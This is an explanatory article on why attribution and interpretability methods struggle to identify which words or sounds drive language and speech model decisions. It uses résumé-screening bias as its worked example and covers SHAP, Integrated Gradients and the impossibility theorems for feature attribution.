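# Limits of interpretability methods for finding which inputs drive language and speech models

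## What a language or speech model takes in, and what it means for an input to drive its output

Interpretability research studies why a trained machine-learning model produces the outputs it does. Some of this research tries to identify which parts of a text or recording led to the model's output. Employers use language models, which take in and produce text, to screen job applications, and websites use them to flag comments. Speech models, which take in recorded sound, score the voices of callers and job candidates. Someone rejected by such a system, or a court hearing their case, may want to know which parts of the input led to the decision.

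A model might take in a résumé and answer "interview" or "reject." The résumé might include a name, Emily Carter; a college; the line "captain, women's chess club"; and eight years of experience. This applicant is invented, but the chess club comes from a real case. In *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to review résumés, and that its experimental tool gave candidates one to five stars. In the copy Arab News published under the same title, people familiar with the matter said the system penalized résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain," and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges.

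Sex, like race, age and disability, is a protected attribute, meaning that the law forbids discrimination based on it. Emily Carter's résumé never states her sex, but her name and her chess club each reveal it. An input that reveals a protected attribute without naming it is called a proxy. Researchers use proxies deliberately. For example, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the name on identical résumés to stand for gender. Proxies are harder to control in a deployed system. Amazon edited its programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Reuters' sources said this did not guarantee that the programs wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research by Raghavan and colleagues showing that a hiring tool can disadvantage a group even when its inputs exclude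 protected attributes.

### How a language model turns text into probabilities

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens for Qwen-7B, a Chinese model from 2023, and 248,320 for Qwen3.5-4B, from 2026. Common words usually get one token each. A rare surname or the name of a small college may take three or four, and "women's" typically takes two, so the model's units differ from the words and names a reader would point to.

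A transformer, the standard design for language models, looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one position in the text. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, so a 300-token résumé would produce about 39 million numbers, counting only the final result of each layer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists six deeper models, with between 40 and 88 layers.

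Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network transforms the activation at each position separately. Attention works through units called heads, of which a layer may have several dozen. For position i, a head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i. The weights sum to 1, and the head adds up the activations in those proportions:

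output at position i = Σ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W, summed over all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the activation that enters the layer at position j, and W is a matrix of numbers learned in training. After a few layers, the activation at the token "club" also reflects other tokens, which may include "women's," "chess" and the name at the top of the page. Because the later layers work on these mixtures, it is hard to trace an output back to single words.

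Attention in these models runs only backward, from a position to earlier ones, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input. From the final activation there, the model computes a score, or logit, z(w) for every token w in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

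For Emily Carter, the model might assign a probability of 0.41 to "interview" and 0.58 to "reject," with the remaining 0.01 spread over about 248,000 other tokens. The surrounding software then picks the most likely token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Predicting the next token is also the task on which developers train the model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that this task favors any distinction that reduces prediction errors. If separating the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge helps to predict the words that follow, training will tend to make the model represent the two differently. The same reasoning applies to names. Knowing whether a person in a text is a man or a woman helps to predict later pronouns, so a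 language model has probably learned the link between names and sex during training, before anyone gives it a résumé.

### Two ways to build a speech system

A sound recording is a series of air pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 or 24,000 per second, rather than a sequence of tokens. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, point out that nothing in the signal separates the words from the other properties of the sound. Engineers have two main ways of converting a recording into input for a language model.

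One way to give speech to a language model is to have a speech recognizer transcribe it first, so that an ordinary language model can work on the transcript. Engineers call this a cascade or a chained pipeline. The other design feeds the sound in directly. A speech encoder turns the waveform into a series of activations, and a smaller network, the adapter, reshapes them to fit the language model. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes the usual version, in which the adapter's outputs ("soft tokens") sit in the input next to the ordinary tokens of a written instruction. Companies sell both designs. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes a single model that interprets audio and responds in speech, and recommends the chained pipeline to developers who want to inspect the text between stages. It also describes a hybrid, in which a live voice model handles the conversation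 and passes the reasoning to a separate backend.

A system's design determines which properties of a voice can affect its decisions. In a cascade, a hesitation or an accent can reach the language model only by changing the transcript, and much of this information is lost. *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning* (2026) tested how well cascades spot mispronounced words. One that paired the recognizer Whisper Large with the language model Mistral-7B caught 3.4% of them, and one that paired Wav2vec2 Large with Llama-3.1-8B caught 11.8%. The information that does reach the language model may arrive as a transcription error. In an example from Billa's *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), "mountie" was transcribed as "Amante," which removed the clue that the question was about Canada, and the system answered New York instead of Toronto.

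A direct model has access to tone and pitch but may not use them. Billa compared the direct model Ultravox with a cascade built on the same language model. When both sorted spoken news items by topic, their answers agreed almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Pitch and loudness remained detectable in Ultravox's activations up to the last layer Billa examined, but erasing them lowered the model's accuracy at recognizing emotion and sarcasm by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

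### "Drives" as a claim about what would have happened

Saying that part of an input drives the output is a counterfactual claim. It means that if that part had been different and everything else the same, the output would have been different. Anyone with access to a model can check this directly by changing the input and running the model again. Nobody can do the same with a person, such as a recruiter, because the original decision can't be rerun with a different name on the page. In the simplest version of the test, which Ferrando and colleagues describe, the tester removes one token and subtracts the new probability of the answer from the old one.

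Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a test of this kind on fourteen models. They built pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, employment history, age and gender, but gave one a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. They then had each model answer yes or no on whether each candidate should get a phone screen. For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, the two answers differed in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. Only the candidate with the White name got a yes in 953 of these, and only the candidate with the Black name did in the other 443. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by all 24,024, gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points that the study reports.

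The name drove the verdict in 5.8% of the pairs, but the gap between the groups is smaller because changes in opposite directions cancel. This effect is stronger in Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, where the name changed 3,643 verdicts, about 15%, while the gap was 3.01 points, this time in favor of Black names. A model with no average gap could therefore still decide many individual cases by the name. The study compares names only across groups, so it doesn't show how many verdicts would also have changed between two White names or two Black names.

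Gao and colleagues set every model to return its most likely answer. If the software samples answers at random instead, the same résumé can get "interview" on one run and "reject" on the next, with nothing else changed. A tester then has to compare the answers' probabilities or the results of many runs.

### Three choices that change the answer

Whether the word "women's" drove Emily Carter's rejection still depends on what the tester compares the input with, what counts as one input, and which output needs explaining.

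Take the comparison. The probabilities below are invented, but nothing about a language model rules them out.

| Line on the résumé | Probability of "interview" |
|---|---|
| captain, women's chess club | 0.41 |
| captain, men's chess club | 0.44 |
| captain, chess club | 0.52 |
| no such line | 0.40 |

The line raised her score slightly compared with a résumé that listed no club. Her score was three points lower than with "men's chess club" and eleven points lower than with plain "chess club", and eleven points was enough to turn a rejection into an interview. All of these results are correct, but they answer different questions. The first comparison tests whether the club mattered, the second whether the sex it implies mattered, and the third whether mentioning sex at all mattered. Methods that score tokens also need a baseline for comparison, such as a blank text or silence, and Palikhe,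 Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, note that it is unclear how to choose one for one widely used family of scores. Swapping real values can also be a problem, because one swap may change two facts. Replacing "Mr." with "Mrs." changes the person's sex and reveals that she is married, and a first name can also convey education, income and citizenship.

The choice of unit matters as much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates explanations that score single tokens from those that score pairs of tokens or longer spans. A person asking about a résumé usually has something larger in mind, such as the fact that the applicant is a woman, which has no single location in the text. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on which words a tester counts as part of that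 fact. They completed 2,484 anonymous résumés in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, honorific, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Five models estimated a salary, each in the role of a regular recruiter and of a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimates were higher for the male version, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

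Keita and colleagues then varied the parts separately on 300 résumés and four of the models. With the descriptions held constant, a male name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. Male-coded descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A tester who counts descriptions such as "empathetic" as part of how a résumé conveys gender will therefore report the whole gap as a gender effect, while one who counts them as ordinary content will report a smaller effect or, for some models, none. The unit is even harder to define in speech, because a tone of voice extends over the whole recording and a tester cannot cut it out like a word.

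The finding also depends on which output is measured. Keita and colleagues also had the models recommend jobs and write a short rationale for each candidate. The job lists tilted only slightly toward management for the male versions, while the rationales described the women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, largely because the models echoed the descriptions in the résumés. A tester who looked only at job lists would have reported a much milder result than one who looked at salaries. Even a single verdict can be measured in more than one way. In the table above, the step from 0.41 to 0.44 changes the probability but not the rejection.

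The choice of target can change how prompt tokens rank even when the model and answer stay the same. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used one method to score prompt tokens on 120 questions and varied only the target: the answer's logit, its probability, or the logarithm of that probability. The resulting rankings correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order.

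Nguyen raises a further difficulty with models that write at length. Each token a model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so if it writes a paragraph about Emily Carter before its verdict, that paragraph is also an input to the verdict. In the same experiment, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score and the user's question received 25%. But the résumé shaped the paragraph, so such a result doesn't show that the résumé hardly mattered. An analyst has to decide whether to hold the paragraph constant or let the model write a new one for each altered résumé.

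### Why a complete list of drivers is out of reach

Even after all three choices are made, removing each part in turn and noting what happens fails when parts act jointly. Suppose the model rejects Emily Carter if either her name or her chess club marks her as a woman. Removing only one of them still leads to a rejection, so neither appears to have any influence, although removing both would get her the interview. A part may also matter only when another is present. Eight years of experience, for example, may count for a great deal next to a relevant job title and for nothing without one. Sun gives an example from fact-checking, where the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence supports the verdict, and no score for a single token can express that match.

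To catch every joint effect, a tester would have to try every combination of parts. Each part is either present or absent, so n parts have 2ⁿ subsets. For a résumé of 300 tokens, that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ runs of the model, which is far too many to carry out. Testing only pairs would take 44,850 runs, which is feasible, and testing only triples would take 4,455,100, which requires a lot of computation, but neither search would find an effect that depends on four tokens together. These counts cover only the removal of tokens. If any token could be replaced by any other, a vocabulary of 248,320 would allow about 10¹⁶¹⁸ different texts of the same length.

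A tester can reduce the number of runs in two ways, each with a drawback. The first is to use bigger parts. If the only parts are the name, the college, the club and the experience, sixteen runs cover every combination, but they can't separate the effect of "women's" from that of "chess." The second is to assume that the parts do not interact, in which case 301 runs are enough. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify this assumption behind the heat maps that color each word by its importance, and they decline to endorse it.

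Even unlimited computing power would not always settle how much each input contributes to an output. When the name and the club are each enough to cause a rejection, the full table of results shows exactly how the model behaves, but not how much of the rejection to attribute to the name. Some scoring methods attribute half to each, which is a reasonable convention but does not follow from the results.

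### Four families of tools

Nobody can produce the complete list, so researchers approximate it or look for other evidence. Attribution scores give each part of the input a number meant to measure its contribution to the output. These scores are compact and easy to display, but they reduce all joint effects to one number per part.

Other researchers examine a model's internal activity, for example by training a small classifier to predict an applicant's sex from the model's activations. This can show that the activations contain certain information, but that information may have little effect on the model's output, as with pitch in Ultravox.

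A third source is the model's own written reasons, either reasoning before the answer or an explanation after it. Anyone can follow them, but the model generates them token by token like any other text, and that process doesn't guarantee that they mention what changed the decision.

Finally, testers can alter the input and compare outputs, as Gao and colleagues did. These tests measure what drives the output in the sense defined above, but only for the alterations tried, and they don't explain the mechanism.

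### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation from any of these tools can be good in two different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. "Rejected for insufficient experience" is a plausible explanation of Emily Carter's case, because recruiters do reject people for that. If the model would have given the same answer with fifteen years of experience instead of eight, the explanation is probably not faithful.

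An explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness can easily differ, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse them. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since it would give the judge no reason to look further. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue, because it means trying to persuade people whether or not the model was right.

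Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the highlights that looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights had anything to do with how the model worked. Sun accordingly treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from the other two.

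Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful. Because an explanation is simpler than the model, it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. Counterfactual tests partly answer this. For example, an explanation that attributes Emily Carter's poor result to her experience implies that a longer career would have raised her chances. A tester can change her years of experience and run the model again. The explanation fails if the probability stays the same. A change shows that experience played some part, though the name and the chess club may have too.

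## Attribution scores: how they are computed and what they cannot tell

Software that displays attribution scores might shade "eight years" green on Emily Carter's résumé because its score is positive, and "women's" red because its score is negative. Several formulas for these scores are in common use, and they can give the same word in the same résumé different scores even when each is computed correctly.

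In the formulas below, f(x) is the output to explain, such as the probability or the logit of "interview." x₁ to xₙ are the parts of the input, x′ is the baseline, and φᵢ is the score of part i.

### Five formulas

The gradient is the cheapest score. It measures how fast the output changes as one part of the input changes:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all parts of the input. In a language model, xᵢ is a token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up for that token, so the gradient is also a list. A common way to get one score per token is to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.

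The gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes in the input, so it can miss a part of the input that mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x raised the output to 1. Similarly, if a résumé screener gave no extra credit for experience beyond five years, the gradient for an applicant's eight years of experience would be 0, even if that experience had earned her an interview.

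Leave-one-out, the removal test described above, takes a larger step:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

In the invented results above, deleting "women's" raised the probability of "interview" from 0.41 to 0.52, so the word's score is −0.11. But the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data, and some of the change in output may then come from the oddness of the text rather than from the missing word.

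Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with flat stretches. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the score is 1, which matches the actual rise. Computers approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. Because the small changes along the path add up to the total change, the scores do as well:

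φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Researchers call this property completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the parts of the input. Imagine adding them to an empty text one at a time and noting how much the output changes when part i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

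φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of parts that excludes i

In this formula, v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present, |S| is the number of parts in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before i. Several earlier methods had used these values to explain model predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a common standard under the name SHAP. They proved that these are the only scores of this additive kind with all three of the following properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing part gets 0, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes more.

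Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. For text, *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the output for an empty string as an example of a reference. Calculating Shapley values exactly for an input with n parts requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of those parts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 parts, so for longer inputs software samples some of the orders in which the parts can be added. For a 300-token résumé, each sampled order takes about 300 runs of the model.

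LIME, the last of the five, fits a simple model to the complicated one. It deletes random sets of words, records the output for each shortened text, and looks for the weighted sum of words that best predicts those outputs. If zᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 when it is absent, LIME chooses the scores that minimize

Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − (φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ) ]² + a penalty for complexity

The weight π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original. LIME uses weights chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that with different weights and no penalty, the same regression produces Shapley values exactly. The scores must then add up to the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on the empty one. LIME's own weights do not guarantee this.

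Attention weights alone are not attribution scores, even though a model computes them anyway and they assign a number to every earlier token. An attention weight describes the mixing in one head at one layer, and it doesn't depend on which output someone wants to explain. It is never negative, and it leaves out what the later layers do with the mixture. After the first few layers, activations already combine several words, so a large weight on the position of "club" need not reflect the word itself. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which quite different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions. Some attribution methods start from attention, but they then trace the output back through the rest of the network.

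### Two cues that are each enough, and two words that count only together

The model described earlier rejects Emily Carter if either her name or her chess club marks her as a woman. It outputs 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise. Removing either cue alone leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives each cue a score of 1 − 1 = 0. A reader relying on these scores alone would wrongly conclude that her sex played no part.

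Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the inputs. If the name comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the club adds nothing. If the club comes first, the contributions are reversed, so each input gets a score of one half.

Now suppose a screener for data jobs outputs 1 only if a résumé contains both "machine" and "learning," because "machine" alone could come from a machine shop job and "learning" alone from a teaching post. When both words are present, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1. The Shapley calculation is the same as before, except that the word added second now gets all the credit, so each word's average is again one half.

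The gradient methods require outputs for input values between 0 (cue absent) and 1 (cue present). The formula x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ gives these outputs when either cue is enough, and x₁x₂ gives them when both are necessary. The table shows each cue's score under all five methods, with an empty text as the baseline. The LIME scores use no complexity penalty and a weight that halves with each word removed.

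| Method | Either cue is enough | Both words are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Gradients and leave-one-out distinguish the two models, but their scores add up to 0 for one model and 2 for the other, although the output changed by 1 in both. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values correctly add up to 1 but are identical for the two models, so someone who sees "one half, one half" can't tell whether deleting one cue would change nothing or reverse the decision. LIME separates the models here only because of the chosen weights. With equal weights, it would also give each cue one half in both models.

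In this small example, an extra score for the pair would distinguish the case where either cue is enough from the case where both are necessary. The score is the output with both cues, minus the two outputs with only one cue, plus the output with neither. It is −1 when either cue is enough and +1 when both are necessary. Sarpong and Commey describe extensions of Shapley values and Integrated Gradients that compute scores for pairs or larger groups. For a whole résumé, though, a reader would have to interpret tens of thousands of pairs.

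The two complete methods, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, can also give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the whole score to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the score equally between the two numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

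Changing the baseline can have a similar effect. In the "machine learning" example, suppose the baseline is a résumé that already contains "machine." Integrated Gradients then gives "machine" a score of 0 and "learning" a score of 1, since only "learning" differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey, who work through the same formula, regard both sets of scores as valid, each for a different comparison.

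Computing v(S) for Shapley values also requires choosing what replaces the missing parts, and this choice matters a great deal for questions about discrimination. One option is to fill them in from other inputs regardless of what is present. Another is to use whatever usually accompanies the parts that are present. If a model uses only whether an applicant went to a certain college, and in the data the people from that college are exactly the members of the women's chess club, the first option gives the college the entire score and the club 0. The second gives them half each, because club membership reveals whether the applicant went to the college. A nonzero score under the second option therefore doesn't show that the model uses club membership. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way but used the first as an approximation, and most software now does the same.

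### A theorem about complete and linear scores

Completeness is attractive because it seems to give attribution scores a meaning. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies it by saying that it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions." In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two natural inferences from the scores are unsafe: that a positive score means more of the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero means the feature makes no difference.

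The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input, or its average output over the baselines if there are several. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

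Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of scores as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know, for example, whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output or lower it. The user sees the scores but not the model, and gives an answer, possibly with the help of a coin. Specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models whose output would rise. Sensitivity is the lowest chance among all models whose output would fall. The theorem states that for any rule the user might follow,

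specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than that.

The core of the proof needs only one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at f(1) − f(0). Suppose model A outputs the logit f(x) = x, while model B's logit is 0 at x = 0, rises to 2 at x = 0.5, falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling after that. The feature's score is 1 − 0 = 1 in both models, but raising x slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

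Let h be the probability that a user who sees a score of 1 answers "it would fall." A is one of the models whose output rises, so the user is right about A with probability 1 − h, and specificity can't exceed 1 − h. B is one of the models whose output falls, so the user is right about B with probability h, and sensitivity can't exceed h. The sum of specificity and sensitivity is therefore at most 1.

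Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If the model adds separate functions of the other features, the first feature's score stays at 1 for both A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, for any behavior near the input and any score, there is a model with both. For example, a model whose output starts at 1, falls to 0 at x = 0.5 and climbs back to 1 at x = 1 has a score of 0, although its output is rising steeply at the input. They cite researchers who analyzed clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The scores alone don't justify that conclusion.

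The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that at least some of the baseline lies outside the region the user is asking about. It also assumes that the models are flexible enough to bend the way B does. This holds for neural networks but not for linear models, for which the scores do give the right answer.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem describes the worst case, since it defines specificity and sensitivity by the least favorable model. Training may rarely produce models like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, they proved that under certain baselines a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

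They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of images and five of tabular data on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines. For a sample of inputs, they checked whether the scores predicted the effect of raising or lowering a feature, and whether the scores identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. This makes the worst-case reply much weaker, at least for those two questions, although none of the datasets contained text.

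Simpler scores can answer some questions. The gradient is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, so it gives the right answer for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always show whether an output is sensitive to a change in a feature, if the change is small enough. Complete and linear methods lack this guarantee even for tiny changes, because their scores also depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline. In the experiments, gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but they were no better than SHAP on the image data.

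The most useful reply is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, an effect of that size must be visible over a whole stretch of values, so random queries will eventually land on it. Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting the effect with n queries as

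1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the size of the effect, δ the size of the change and L the steepest possible slope. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query succeeds with a probability of 0.4, and five queries find the effect 92% of the time. The test never reports an effect that isn't there. The cost rises quickly if several features may vary together. For ten features, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

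### What carries over to words

Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem for continuous features, such as years of experience, but add that the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. This covers word replacement, since each position in a text can hold any token in the vocabulary. In the earlier table of invented probabilities, Emily Carter's résumé received 0.41 with the line "captain, women's chess club" and 0.40 without it. If that line is the only difference from the baseline, any complete method must give it an attribution score of +0.01. The probability with "men's chess club" was 0.44, but the attribution score would be the same if it were 0.10 or 0.90, so the score can't show whether a man with the same hobby would have done better.

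If a single word can only be present or absent, there are no intermediate values that could produce a curve like B's. With everything else fixed, the word's score is then the effect of removing it. When several words can be absent, they can interact, and a word's score may again not show the effect of removing it. In both of the examples with two cues, the Shapley values were one half, although removing a cue had no effect in one and reversed the outcome in the other.

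A baseline that matches the question avoids this. If the baseline is the same résumé with "men's" in place of "women's," only one part differs, so by completeness its score is 0.41 − 0.44 = −0.03. That correctly answers the question about sex, but a counterfactual test gives the same result with two runs of the model and no attribution method.

Gradients are less helpful for text than for numbers, since a word can't be increased slightly. A small step away from the embedding of "women's" reaches a point that matches no token, and the embedding of "men's" is some distance away. Most points on the path that Integrated Gradients uses also match no token. Nguyen points to two later methods that take other paths between the embeddings and so get different scores.

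### Correlated inputs and retrained models

Another problem arises when two inputs are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, as a first name and a pronoun often do. A model can predict well by relying mostly on either one, and small chance differences between training runs may determine which.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. They call a ranking faithful if it agrees with the model's own scores, stable if it stays the same after retraining with a different random seed, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This meaning of "complete" differs from the one above.

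The proof assumes that training can produce one model in which income has a higher score than debt, and another in which debt has a higher score than income. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above debt. A stable ranking must then put income above debt for both models, which contradicts the second model's scores, so the ranking is not faithful. No other premise is needed. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, and they argue that the premise holds for standard training methods whenever the features play symmetrical roles in the data.

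Their main example is a lender that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings, they write, SHAP can rank income as the most important factor about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. The main reason given in a loan refusal letter could then depend on the random seed.

Another theorem applies this to fairness audits. Suppose one feature is a proxy for a protected attribute, such as a zip code that reveals race, and another is an ordinary feature, such as income. If the two are strongly correlated and about equally important on average, an audit that ranks them by one model's SHAP scores will flag the proxy about half the time. Audits of two separately trained models will disagree about half the time.

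Caraker and colleagues describe such an audit as a coin flip, but the randomness comes from training. A deployed model's exact scores are fixed, and an auditor who finds that it relies on zip codes may well be right about that model. The theorem undermines extending findings from that model to others. A clean audit is no evidence about next month's retrained version, and a ranking from one model is poor evidence of which factor matters in the population.

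The result is also limited to features of equal importance. When one feature clearly matters more, the ranking becomes stable, although it is uncertain how large the difference must be. With a correlation of 0.9 and the same modest difference in effect, the order flipped in 48% of comparisons in one of the paper's simulations and never in another.

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging their scores. On synthetic data, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of flips from 16–19% to 3–4%. Features of equal importance end up roughly tied. The averaged scores accurately describe what the training method tends to produce, but they describe the one model that rejected a particular applicant less accurately, because the other 24 had no part in the decision. Retraining 25 times is also far more practical for a small credit model than for a large language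 model.

### When the model's own words are part of the input

The formulas in this section all start from one output, f(x), whereas a model that writes a paragraph produces hundreds, with its own earlier words among the inputs. Nguyen argues that an attribution score for generated text has no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified five things, which together form an "attribution contract":

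- the number to explain, such as a logit or a probability
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- which output to explain, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
- which parts of the input may receive a score

In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir." If an attribution method scores every earlier token, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est," because those words make an adjective likely. If it holds the French words fixed and scores only the English prompt, the credit goes to "black." Both results are correct, but only the second shows where the meaning of "noir" came from.

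Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt hardly mattered because the model's own words received most of the attribution. Scoring only the prompt avoids this mistake but misses any influence the prompt had through those words. If "women's" on Emily Carter's résumé led the model to write "limited leadership experience," and that phrase led to the rejection, "women's" could still get a low score. The analyst would also have to explain why the model wrote that phrase to capture the influence of "women's."

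In Nguyen's question-answering experiment, fixing the model's earlier words also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.63, and nearly half of the top five tokens were different.

An analyst may also need to hold some of the model's internal selections fixed. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, and a router selects a few of them for each token. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router's selection can switch, which makes the output jump. Gradients do not capture jumps, so the scores no longer add up to the total change in output. Nguyen found that in one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B, the gap was typically 47% of the total change with 200 steps. Keeping the router's original selection throughout reduced the gap to 17%.

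Integrated Gradients is therefore not complete on such a model, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which proves that scores can mislead, does not apply to it there. This does not prove that the scores are reliable. Nguyen also removed the highest-scoring tokens to see how much the output changed, and the scores beat random rankings for 91% of the generated tokens tested. The scores' performance on this test had little to do with how far they were from adding up as completeness requires.

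## Checking attributions, and using them to find bias in text classifiers

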